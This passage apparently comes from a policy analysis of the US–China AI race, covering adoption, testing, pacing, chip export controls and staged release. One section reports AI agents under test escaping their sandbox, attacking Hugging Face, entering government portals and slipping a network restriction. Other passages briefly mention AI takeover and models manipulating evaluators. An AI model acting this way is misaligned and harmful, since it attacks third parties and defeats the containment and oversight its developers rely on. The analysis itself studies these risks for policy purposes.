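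This would shorten some steps of adoption more than others. Suppose that software work takes up 10 of the leader's 24 months and 5 of the follower's 12, and that AI makes it five times as fast. The leader then needs 16 months and the follower 8, so the lead in use becomes 8 + 8 − 16 = 0. The follower loses its four-month advantage because the leader had more software work to speed up. But the leader still has 14 months of approvals, training and reorganisation, which an agent can help to prepare but cannot carry out on its own authority.

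Organisations may also install AI quickly without changing how they work. Pruet and colleagues compare this to the early use of electricity, when factories simply substituted it for their central source of mechanical power. Using a chatbot to draft the same reports to Congress is a similar change. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, told Pruet's team that an organisation that cannot absorb AI is like someone facing a feast with his jaw wired shut, and that AI's effect on armed forces depends mainly on "the assimilation process".

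### American and Chinese adoption in numbers

China's AI Plus programme aims to put AI into manufacturing, health care, education, scientific research and government services. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, says that Chinese policymakers want to strengthen these sectors rather than pursue artificial general intelligence. Chinese companies spend less on AI than American ones, both because of this difference in aims and because China is short of capital. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025, and the four largest American cloud companies plan to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026.

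Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. But downloads are a poor measure of national adoption because they come from all over the world and exclude closed models. Anthropic, which sells closed models, says that businesses use Chinese open-weight models less than closed frontier ones.

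China is also strong in hardware. The Chinese company Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and Chinese carmakers are still experimenting with such robots on their assembly lines. But Chan notes that the industry widely regards two American companies, Waymo and Tesla, as the leaders in self-driving technology.

The United States is not the leading adopter either. The Cipher Brief cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which ranks the country 24th in the world, with an adoption rate of 28 percent, compared with 61 percent in Singapore and 54 percent in the United Arab Emirates. These rates cover civilian use, but they show that states without a leading developer can adopt AI faster than the country with the best models. Such states still depend on foreign suppliers. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, called it "irresponsible to be reliant on any one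 partner", even though he can choose among several American companies.

Ding thinks the United States is better placed than China to spread AI through its economy. He points to weaknesses in China's software engineering skills and in its companies' use of digital technology. He believes China is much worse at spreading technology than most people assume, according to Lawfare's introduction to an interview with him. His book came out before much of China's current push, so the balance may have shifted since. China is ahead in downloads of open-weight models and probably in making robots, and the United States is far ahead in spending, but none of these figures measures how well either country's offices, factories and armed forces use AI.

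### When testing speeds adoption

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect models to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than the models will. They think these limits can change. For example, if AI discovers drugs faster than clinical trials can test them, regulators could ask whether computer simulations might make testing more efficient. They also see resistance to self-driving cars that are already safer than human drivers as an obstacle to progress.

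Testing takes time, but whether a state in a hurry should do less of it depends on what users would do without the test. The decision to rely on a model has a threshold, like the embassy evacuation in the forecasting example. The model's chance of being right should be above C / (B + C), where B is the benefit of a right answer and C is the harm from a wrong one. Suppose a new model is equally likely to be right 95 percent or 75 percent of the time, and a three-month test would show which. Without the test, the user's best estimate is 85 percent.

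| Task | Cost of an error (C / B) | Accuracy needed | Without the test | With the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting memos | 1 | 50% | Use now | Use in three months, whatever the result |
| Sorting satellite images | 4 | 80% | Use now | Use in three months if the model is good |
| Identifying targets | 9 | 90% | Don't use | Use in three months if the model is good |

For memos, the test only causes delay, because no result would change the decision to adopt the model. For satellite images, it delays the use of a good model but prevents the use of a bad one. For targeting, it speeds up adoption, because a careful commander would never use an untested model. A state that skipped all three tests would adopt AI sooner for paperwork but later for the work that matters most in a war, unless it ordered commanders to use models they had good reason to distrust.

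A test helps only if it resembles real use. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, describes a tool from the health-software company Epic meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but much worse in hospitals. Such a failure can also make doctors reluctant to use the next tool, even if that one works. The experts interviewed by Pruet and colleagues wanted places where officers could safely experiment and train with AI, which would let them see its mistakes before lives depended on it.

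Accountability can have a similar effect. If an officer will be blamed for following a wrong AI recommendation but get no credit for following a right one, ignoring the system is the safe choice. Clear rules on who may rely on the system, and records of what it recommended and why someone acted on it, reduce that risk for the officer. They also help investigators find the cause of an error, so the force can fix one fault without withdrawing the whole system.

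Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has redefined responsible AI as "objectively truthful AI capabilities, employed securely and within the laws". Even under this new definition, someone has to test a model to find out whether it is truthful and secure.

The easiest delay to remove is repeated testing. In the United States, a system needs an authority to operate before it can run on a military network, and one office may not accept another's approval. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that Hegseth has told the Pentagon's AI office to make such approvals quickly transferable between offices. If four commands each spent three months on the same tests, one after another, the last would wait a year. If they accepted the first command's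 results, all four could start after three months, except any whose unusual network or mission required testing the model again.

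## Whether a leader can do without safety and security measures

Testing that helps users trust a model can earn back its cost. Other safety and security work, such as monitoring AI agents or protecting a company's computers, may take months that a rival can use to catch up. A state that is ahead could skip this work to protect its lead, or do it and accept a smaller lead.

### The case for putting the lead first

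Anthropic makes the best-developed case in its May 2026 paper, where it worries about who would take over the frontier if American companies slowed down. By its count, only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and none had published tests for CBRN risks. That count is somewhat out of date, since DeepSeek has now had an outside assessment. Still, a state has good reason to care who reaches a dangerous capability first, because that developer decides who gets to use it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to defenders. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, Anthropic argues, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into American infrastructure.

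Caution also puts a company at a disadvantage in a close race. If two companies have equally good models and one spends three months testing its next model, the other can release first and win the customers. Both might prefer that everyone test, but neither wants to be the only one.

A large lead would remove this pressure. In Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. An American company could test a new model for six months and still be first. Anthropic also expects such a lead to give Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade.

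None of this implies that a leader can do without safety measures. Anthropic calls a lead a "fundamental prerequisite" for getting favourable terms from authoritarian states, so it treats a lead as a condition for governance rather than a replacement for it.

Anthropic has a great deal of money at stake. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the company raised more than $81 billion in November in the largest initial share offering on record. Investors and officials are more likely to support Anthropic if they believe that American companies must stay ahead.

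The least certain part of the case is what a lead would achieve. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) responds to a similar argument by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances. This is a serious problem for a leader without safeguards, because a lead may do it more harm than good if it cannot control the system.

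The claim about bargaining power has had a small test. In September 2026, when the American lead was a matter of months, President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety, as Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. A longer lead might have produced a stronger agreement, but the two sides did not need one to start cooperating. Trump later told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was "leading China by a lot" and would keep it that way. He used the lead as a reason not to slow down, whereas Anthropic hopes that a lead will make a government more willing to be careful.

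### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model to study how a close race affects caution. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

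Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival, so a team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ (delta). If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of almost s − Δ, so that is what it can expect to gain from winning. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s × (1 − e). Overtaking is worthwhile if

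s − Δ > s × (1 − e)

which simplifies to s > Δ / e. The leader can therefore be only this careful without giving the follower a reason to overtake:

s = Δ / e

If Δ is greater than e, the leader can choose complete safety. The table shows the leader's chance of avoiding a disaster.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 | Enmity of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 20% | 40% |
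| 0.25 | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 100% | 100% |

In the model, doubling the lead doubles s until it reaches 1, which supports Anthropic's view that a longer lead leaves more room for safety. But halving the follower's enmity has the same effect, so diplomacy might do as much for safety as another few months of lead. A policy that lengthens the lead could even reduce safety if it makes the follower more hostile. If it raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raised the follower's enmity from 0.4 to 0.75, the leader's safety would fall from 50 to 40 percent.

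Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1. With two teams and an enmity of 1, the average gap between the teams is one-third, and the chance of a disaster is two-thirds. With five teams, the best two are closer together on average, and the chance of a disaster rises to five-sixths. Surprisingly, the risk with two teams falls from two-thirds to one-half if neither team knows its own capability or the other's. Teams that know they are close have a strong reason to cut corners on safety, so published estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models could make a close race more dangerous.

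The model is simplified, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest refinements such as uncertain information about capabilities, varying levels of enmity between teams and a race that unfolds over time. Teams in the model also cannot copy, steal from or sabotage each other, and no government can make them all slow down. The race has a single winner, and only the winner can cause a disaster, whereas a real company that is behind can also release a dangerous model. In the model, the leader also knows exactly how much risk it is taking. A leader that underestimated the danger might take more risk than the race required, however far ahead it was.

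In the model, precautions always slow a team down, though in practice they can also prevent delays. No one can convert a Δ of 0.2 into months. The model gives a good reason to expect corner-cutting in a close race, but a government cannot use it to work out how much testing it has time for.

### A budget in months

Estimates of the lead in months allow a rougher but more practical calculation. If the leader stops improving its models for m months to test and secure them, and its rival continues at the usual pace, then

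lead left = lead − m

Three months of testing and security work could leave a leader well ahead or use up its whole lead, depending on which estimate for 2026 is right. CAISI put DeepSeek eight months behind in the spring, which would leave a five-month lead after the work. In November, Dan Wang wrote in Freedom Frequency that American companies were six to nine months ahead. Raschka estimated in December that the best open-weight model was about three months behind, which would leave little or no lead.

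A government has to decide without knowing how long the lead is. Suppose it thinks the lead is equally likely to be any whole number of months from three to eight, for an average of 5.5 months.

| Months of testing and security work | Average lead left | Chance that the rival draws level or overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 months | 0% |
| 3 | 2.5 months | 17% |
| 4 | 1.5 months | 33% |
| 5 | 0.5 months | 50% |

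In this example, a government that took the average of five months for safety work would have an even chance of losing its lead. Each month after the second adds a one-in-six chance of losing it, so an extra month is worth taking only if the added safety is worth more than one-sixth of the harm from losing the lead. A government that expected to regain the lead quickly might take all five months. One that thought a rival would use even a brief lead to attack might stop at two, unless it had strong reason to fear its own model more.

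Better information would help the government choose how long to test. If it learned that its lead was eight months, it could test for seven and still be ahead. If the lead was three months, it would know to stop after two. Here knowledge makes caution less likely to lose the lead, whereas in the race model it makes the race more dangerous, because that model also includes the rival's response. A government might therefore want to measure the gap carefully without announcing how close its rival is, although secrecy would make it harder to build trust.

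Subtracting the length of a pause from the leader's lead is too pessimistic if the rival mostly copies. Suppose the rival reaches each level of ability eight months after the leader because it learns from the leader's work. A three-month pause cuts the lead to five months at first. But the rival eventually reaches the level at which the leader paused, has nothing new to copy for three months, and falls eight months behind again. The leader permanently loses time only to the extent that the rival makes progress independently.

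A company can also test one model while it trains the next, so that testing delays the use of the finished model but does not slow research. This approach does not help if the danger comes from the research itself, as it did at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, thousands of AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox, a closed environment for testing unreleased models. Hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on the model-sharing company Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered the attack on July 20 and shut it down, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). A rule that covered only public releases would not have prevented the attack, because the company was still testing the models.

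Kahn reports that OpenAI then stopped training for two weeks. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) describes this as a pause in testing and adds that some of the largest planned training runs were still on hold on August 18. That day, OpenAI announced tighter security and more monitoring. The changes did not prevent an agent under test from using a gap in the network restrictions to reach an outside chatbot on September 20, and the company stopped again. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) says the second stop lasted 11 days.

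The two stops total 25 days, which is about a tenth of an eight-month lead or more than a quarter of a three-month one. OpenAI's full delay may have been longer, because this total leaves out the large training runs it postponed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives another reason for part of the delay, citing early evidence that the upcoming Astra model might reach the company's threshold for "critical" cyber capability. The American lead probably shrank by less than OpenAI's delay, since other American companies could continue working.

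OpenAI lost more time at the end of September, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The cancellation was separate from the break-in. The model fell slightly short on safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. According to Sunil (2026), in *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns*, internal testing had raised concerns about the model's safety and alignment. Epoch AI was testing the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November, so the cancellation probably set OpenAI back by no more than about two months.

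These delays were partly the result of caution. OpenAI chose to stop, and a company that did not care about its agents' attacks would have kept training and released the model, saving 25 days, at least at first. But it would have risked more attacks and perhaps a longer stop on a government's orders. Parrack reports that OpenAI's agents had also got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal and a state parks app in Australia, and that the company has warned more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity. The second escape suggests that two weeks were not enough to fix the problem.

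Even a company that cares only about speed should therefore install some safeguards. They save time if

(p − q) × D > m

where p is the chance of an accident without the safeguards, q is the chance with them, D is the delay an accident would cause and m is the time the safeguards take. Suppose they take half a month and reduce the yearly chance of a two-month stoppage from 50 to 10 percent. They save 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 months a year on average, which is more than they cost. If they reduced the chance only from 20 to 10 percent, they would save 0.2 months and slow the company down. It might then skip them, even if they would have protected many other people, because harm to Hugging Face or a government agency does not appear in its calculation. That is a good reason for a government not to leave the decision entirely to the companies in the race.

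### Whether the United States can afford pacing

Pacing means deliberately running frontier AI research below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI. After the summer's incidents, Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk all called for pacing. Parrack assumes that it would make AI safer and asks whether the United States would lose its advantage over China as a result.

He thinks pacing research might slow a company little or not at all. Runners who pace themselves can finish a long race sooner than those who sprint at the start, and failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. Slower research would also give companies time to protect their models from theft. The evidence that pacing wouldn't slow a company is thin, though, because it comes mainly from one company's problems over one summer, and a slower company might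 have accidents too.

Parrack's argument from compute is stronger. If a leading American company has 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, as he estimates, and both spend the same share on research, the American company could cut its research compute by

1 − 1 / 3.5 ≈ 71 percent

and still have as much as its rival. It could instead keep twice as much as its rival, which would make its research about 1.4 times as fast if speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. That would free 43 percent of its research compute for safety, security or customers. The United States could also use its spare chips to run several AI defenders for every AI attacker that China could field.

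Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose slowing AI development by having companies move compute away from making models more capable. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their compute, and an independent auditor would check the disclosures. In one example, the share of compute used for capabilities research falls from 64 to 19 percent, and the share used to serve customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. If research speed scales with the square root of compute, research would continue at about 54 percent of its previous speed.

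Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover unless governments use it to agree on something more lasting. IFP prefers conditional pacing, which would give companies an incentive to move resources out of automated AI research only after that research crossed a preset risk threshold.

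Parrack considers three objections to pacing, one of which is that China might pool its compute while American companies continue to compete. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* likewise argues that concentrated compute matters more than national totals. It judges that China has enough chips to match American training runs that use about 100,000, but expects a single frontier model to need millions by 2030. If four American companies equally shared nine times China's total compute, each could use 44 percent of its share to match a Chinese project that used every chip in the country. Such a project would also leave China no chips to run AI in its economy or armed forces. Pooling would therefore reduce the room for pacing but not eliminate it.

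Export controls might also fail while the United States was slowing down. If China tripled its compute, the ratio would drop to three to one, and each of the four American companies would have only three-quarters as much as a pooled Chinese project. The United States could not then keep pacing for long, but it would also be in trouble if it had been sprinting. Large numbers of chips take time to buy and install, so a government that watched for them could lift the limit on research before China had caught up. Pacing should therefore be reversible, but the risk that export controls fail is a weak reason never to try it.

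The third objection is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. If it still had its chips, it could put them back into research. A company that did research 1.9 times as fast as its rival would gain 0.9 months on it every month, so it could make up a two-month deficit in

2 / 0.9 ≈ 2.2 months

This would not work if China had already begun a rapid, self-reinforcing acceleration. It would also be too slow if a Chinese company kept its best model secret and nobody in Washington noticed until the company was far ahead. Pacing looks feasible while the compute advantage lasts, but only if the government keeps checking the gap and can change course quickly.

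Most safety measures would reduce a lead much less than pacing would. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the concrete demands of AI safety advocates, which don't include a unilateral pause, would affect the race with China by perhaps 1 or 2 percent. If they reduced a tenfold compute advantage by 2 percent, the United States would still have 9.8 times as much compute as China. The race is therefore a weak reason to skip basic tests and security, even for someone who thinks pacing is too risky.

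### Who should slow down first

A company may want the whole industry to slow down but not want to go first. In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Stan (2026) reported on it in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and the number of signatures later reached 1,171. The signatories, who include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, believe that automated research could soon improve AI faster than people can understand or control it, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

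The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that would make pacing possible, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The letter is good evidence that many people who build frontier models see a problem that a lead alone will not solve. It is weaker evidence of what they would give up, because signing required little of them and committed their employers to nothing. One signatory, OpenAI's Micah Carroll, warned that international competition could leave less and less margin for error. Two months later, he announced that OpenAI had stopped running its most capable models after the second escape. A company can evidently stop on its own for a few days when the danger comes from its own systems, but slowing down for a year would be much harder.

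In November, the day before Anthropic's share offering, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories object that Anthropic is racing to be the first to build self-improving AI, although the company warns that people could lose control of such systems or that a few could use them to gain too much power. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The center also criticised the company for weakening its safety policy in February by dropping its commitments to pause unilaterally (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

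The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible. Members of such a mixed group can all distrust Anthropic without agreeing on what it should do instead, so the statement is not evidence of broad support for pacing. It also does not show that Anthropic is less careful than its competitors, which are racing too.

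The criticism does identify a weakness in the case for putting the lead first. In the race model, a company with a narrow lead that becomes much more careful on its own will lose to a less careful rival, so Anthropic had a reason to drop a promise to pause alone. But a company that postpones caution until its lead is long enough can always decide that the lead is still too short. Outsiders would have more reason to believe the company if it said in advance how long a lead it needed and what it would do once it had that lead. For example, it could promise to spend three months securing any model at least six months ahead of its closest Chinese rival, and let an independent auditor measure the gap.

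## Government controls that protect a lead and controls that use it up

A company that slows down on its own gives up part of its lead, but a government can also slow the rival. If a control delays the leader by m months and the rival by r months, then

new lead = old lead + r − m

Chip export controls and security rules are meant to make r large. Government testing, staged access (giving a new model to chosen users first) and limits on use mostly increase m, in return for safety or time to prepare. Nobody has measured r or m for any of these controls.

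### Chip export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It bans sales of the most advanced chips and allows some others under licence. The licence conditions cap shipments of a product to China at half of what American users receive (Federal Register, 2026). If Chinese companies bought the full amount, the American advantage in that product would be only two to one, far below the overall ratio in compute.

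The best evidence that the controls hold Chinese developers back comes from Chinese executives. Anthropic reports that leading developers name the shortage of compute as a chief constraint and blame the controls for it. One executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge". Anthropic supports the controls and chose which remarks to quote, but the executives are more believable because they were contradicting Chinese officials and state media, who call the controls futile.

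There is also plenty of evidence of evasion. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. If an eight-chip server cost $300,000, that would be about 67,000 chips, a large part of what a frontier training run now uses. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. They could do this without smuggling because export law covered the sale of chips but not their rental over the internet.

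Weak enforcement made this easier. In early 2025 the Commerce Department said it would not enforce a Biden-era rule on worldwide chip exports and would replace it. It did not replace the rule until November 2026, and in the meantime billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). The evasion makes r smaller, but it also suggests that the controls do limit their supply, since Chinese companies would have little reason to smuggle chips or rent them abroad if they could get enough at home.

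Critics think the controls will eventually strengthen China. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, argues that they pushed Huawei to rebuild the whole Chinese chip supply chain and cost American and allied companies hundreds of billions of dollars, some of which would have paid for research. China also retaliated by restricting exports of critical minerals. Anthropic replies that Beijing was already spending heavily on its own chips years before the controls and still cannot make enough good ones. But the controls may still have made that programme grow faster.

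Both sides could be right at different times. Suppose that without controls China would import 10 units of chips a year, and its own output would start at 1 unit and grow by half each year. With controls it imports nothing, but its output doubles each year. Under the controls, China gets fewer chips for the first four years and more from the fifth, and by the end of the seventh it has had more in total. In this invented case the controls are worthwhile only if the years that matter most come early. The reversal would come later if imports would have grown without controls, or if Chinese factories could not keep doubling their output. The forecast that Huawei's output will fall from 4 to 2 percent of Nvidia's between 2026 and 2027 suggests the reversal is not close.

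The Cairo Review also warned that the controls would prevent cooperation on AI safety, but in September 2026, while the controls were in force, Trump and Xi agreed to share information on AI dangers.

### The November 2026 rule

The Commerce Department moved to close the rental loophole on November 16, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will supply "significant" computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. It also requires a licence to ship them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion.

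Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2022, scores about 16,000, so the threshold is

12,000,000 / 16,000 = 750 chips

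This is far too few to train a frontier model. A Chinese company could rent 700 such chips at each of ten sites without crossing the threshold, but only if the sites were not linked, because the rule counts linked data centres as one. Unlinked sites would be of little use for one large training run, though the company could still use them to answer users' questions.

Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for operators that want to keep buying American chips, but weak if they already have all they need.

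The rule also has drawbacks for the United States and its partners. American companies can still bring chips into the five countries without a licence if they meet reporting requirements, but a Malaysian or Brazilian company now needs the US government's permission to build a large AI data centre, which gives it more reason to look for another supplier. *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States enforces the rule. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the summit left the chip dispute unresolved.

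American agencies disagreed about how far to go. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four agencies had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China, but that Commerce had not. Megaspeed says it complies with the law. Trump suggested that Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Treasury and the National Security Council then wrote the new rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The strength of a chip control is therefore limited by a government's willingness to accept the disputes it causes. The new rule has been in force only since November 19, so it is too early to judge its effect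 on Chinese models.

### Security rules for developers

Security rules could protect a lead more directly than chip controls, because a single theft of model weights could wipe it out. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule abolished one legal tool for this, the export-control category for AI model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025. Commerce had never enforced that category, so the change made little practical difference, and export licensing does not stop theft anyway. To prevent theft, a government would have to require stronger protection inside the companies, such as isolated computers and fewer staff with access to the weights. These measures would slow researchers down, which adds to m.

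Countering distillation requires checks on customers. Anthropic wants Congress to state clearly that distillation attacks, as the company calls them, are illegal, and wants American developers and the government to share information about them. A House committee has unanimously approved a bill on the subject. A ban would be hard to enforce against a company in Beijing, but shared information could help developers close suspicious accounts quickly.

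Companies may do less to slow Chinese copying than their government would like. Suppose strict identity checks would drive away 2 percent of a developer's customers and make Chinese copies take five months to appear instead of four. The country's lead would grow by a quarter, but the developer alone would lose revenue, and its customers might move to an American competitor with looser checks. A rule that applied to every developer would remove that problem.

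### Testing before release

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily share certain new frontier models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get them (McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*). He had withdrawn an earlier version over concerns that it might make the United States less competitive (Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*). The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the final order disclaims any authority to require licences for AI models. But it does set up a government-run review period and classified tests under the National Security Agency, according to Ropes & Gray (2026). The review and tests add to the voluntary testing agreements that developers already had with CAISI.

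A 30-day review delays only the release, so its effect on the lead depends on how the rival catches up. Suppose a Chinese company would match a new American model five months after its release. If the company learns by querying the released model, releasing a month later also delays the company by a month, and the lead stays at five months. If it works independently, it finishes on the same date as before, and American customers have the better model for four months instead of five. In both cases the developer loses a month of sales.

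CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* supports the 30-day review and recommends that it cover dangerous abilities in cyberattacks and weapons development, as well as misbehaviour such as manipulating evaluators. It also calls for the process to be as transparent as possible, so that developers can predict what the government will do.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government's use of controls in June was unpredictable. Agencies had until August 1 to design the voluntary framework (Latham & Watkins, 2026), but on June 12, days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to order the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reported that the order covered citizens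 of allied countries and even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not easily sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for every customer. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

The government cited national security, and *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that officials were concerned that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could misuse advanced models. Anthropic thought there might have been a "misunderstanding" about security flaws in Fable 5. According to *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026), the company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases but wanted a process set out in law.

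Commerce partly eased the restrictions in late June and lifted them on June 30 (Engadget, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026). Anthropic began restoring access on July 1. Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks working with the company to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

For 19 days, the order kept American hospitals and banks, as well as foreign spies, from using the leader's best public model. It may have prevented some misuse, but the US government has published no evidence that would let outsiders judge. Foreign customers also learned that the government could cut them off overnight, which gives them a reason to keep a downloadable model as a backup.

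Moonshot released Kimi K3 about two weeks after Fable returned. Developers spend months preparing a model of that size, so Fable's withdrawal is very unlikely to explain why K3 existed or how good it was. The withdrawal could have made some customers more interested in a Chinese alternative, but the timing alone cannot show that it did. Usage records from before, during and after the withdrawal would be better evidence.

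### The adaptation buffer

A developer can also release a model in stages, starting with people who will use it for defence. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who studies AI policy, explains the reasoning in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of reproducing any particular ability falls quickly. An ability that first needs a world-class computing cluster may run on a good gaming computer a couple of years later.

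The most advanced models need enormous numbers of chips, so a government can use chip controls to limit who builds them. The same controls cannot permanently keep criminals from getting a model that can, for example, attack a power grid, because a given ability takes fewer chips to build over time. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large garden. She would use the delay before such an ability spreads, called the adaptation buffer, to make society harder to attack.

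Toner suggests two ways to give defenders more time. Developers can delay open releases of models with dangerous abilities, and researchers can forecast those abilities earlier, so that defenders start work before the first model has them. If a forecast comes three months before a model and an open-weight equivalent comes five months after it, defenders have eight months. Toner admits that this may still be too short if AI improves very quickly or the defences are very hard to build.

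### What Project Glasswing fixed

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, was an early test of this idea. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations, including Apple, the security company CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, so they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar tool. The clearest published result is for Firefox. With the model's help, Firefox's developers fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in April as in an average month of 2025, although this count does not measure how many of the bugs were dangerous.

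Defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities across all the software they examined, but that figure does not measure how many they fixed. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) explain in *Beyond Glasswing* why repair is slower than discovery. Developers have to test each patch in case it breaks something else, as a faulty CrowdStrike update did in 2024, disrupting airports around the world. Everyone who runs the software must then test the patch on their own systems and find a time to install it without interrupting service. AI had so far helped much more with finding flaws than with these later steps.

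Defenders also had only about five months before anyone could download GLM-5.3, which was less time than some experts expected. Ee and Kraprayoon thought open-weight models were about eight months behind the frontier, and CSIS reported that, if China didn't already have such abilities, most assessments gave it slightly less than a year to develop them.

We can estimate what defenders might achieve in that time. If they issue R patches a month, the buffer lasts B months and users take i months to install each patch, then

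flaws closed in time = R × (B − i)

Suppose defenders quickly find 10,000 flaws and issue 1,000 patches a month, and users take two months to install each one. Closing every flaw would take 12 months, but the buffer ends after five, when the open-weight model arrives. By then, users have installed patches for only 1,000 × (5 − 2) = 3,000 flaws. Another 2,000 flaws have patches that users have not installed, and 5,000 have no patch. The table shows what would help.

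| Change | Flaws closed in time | Share of all flaws |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 30% |
| Buffer lasts one month longer | 4,000 | 40% |
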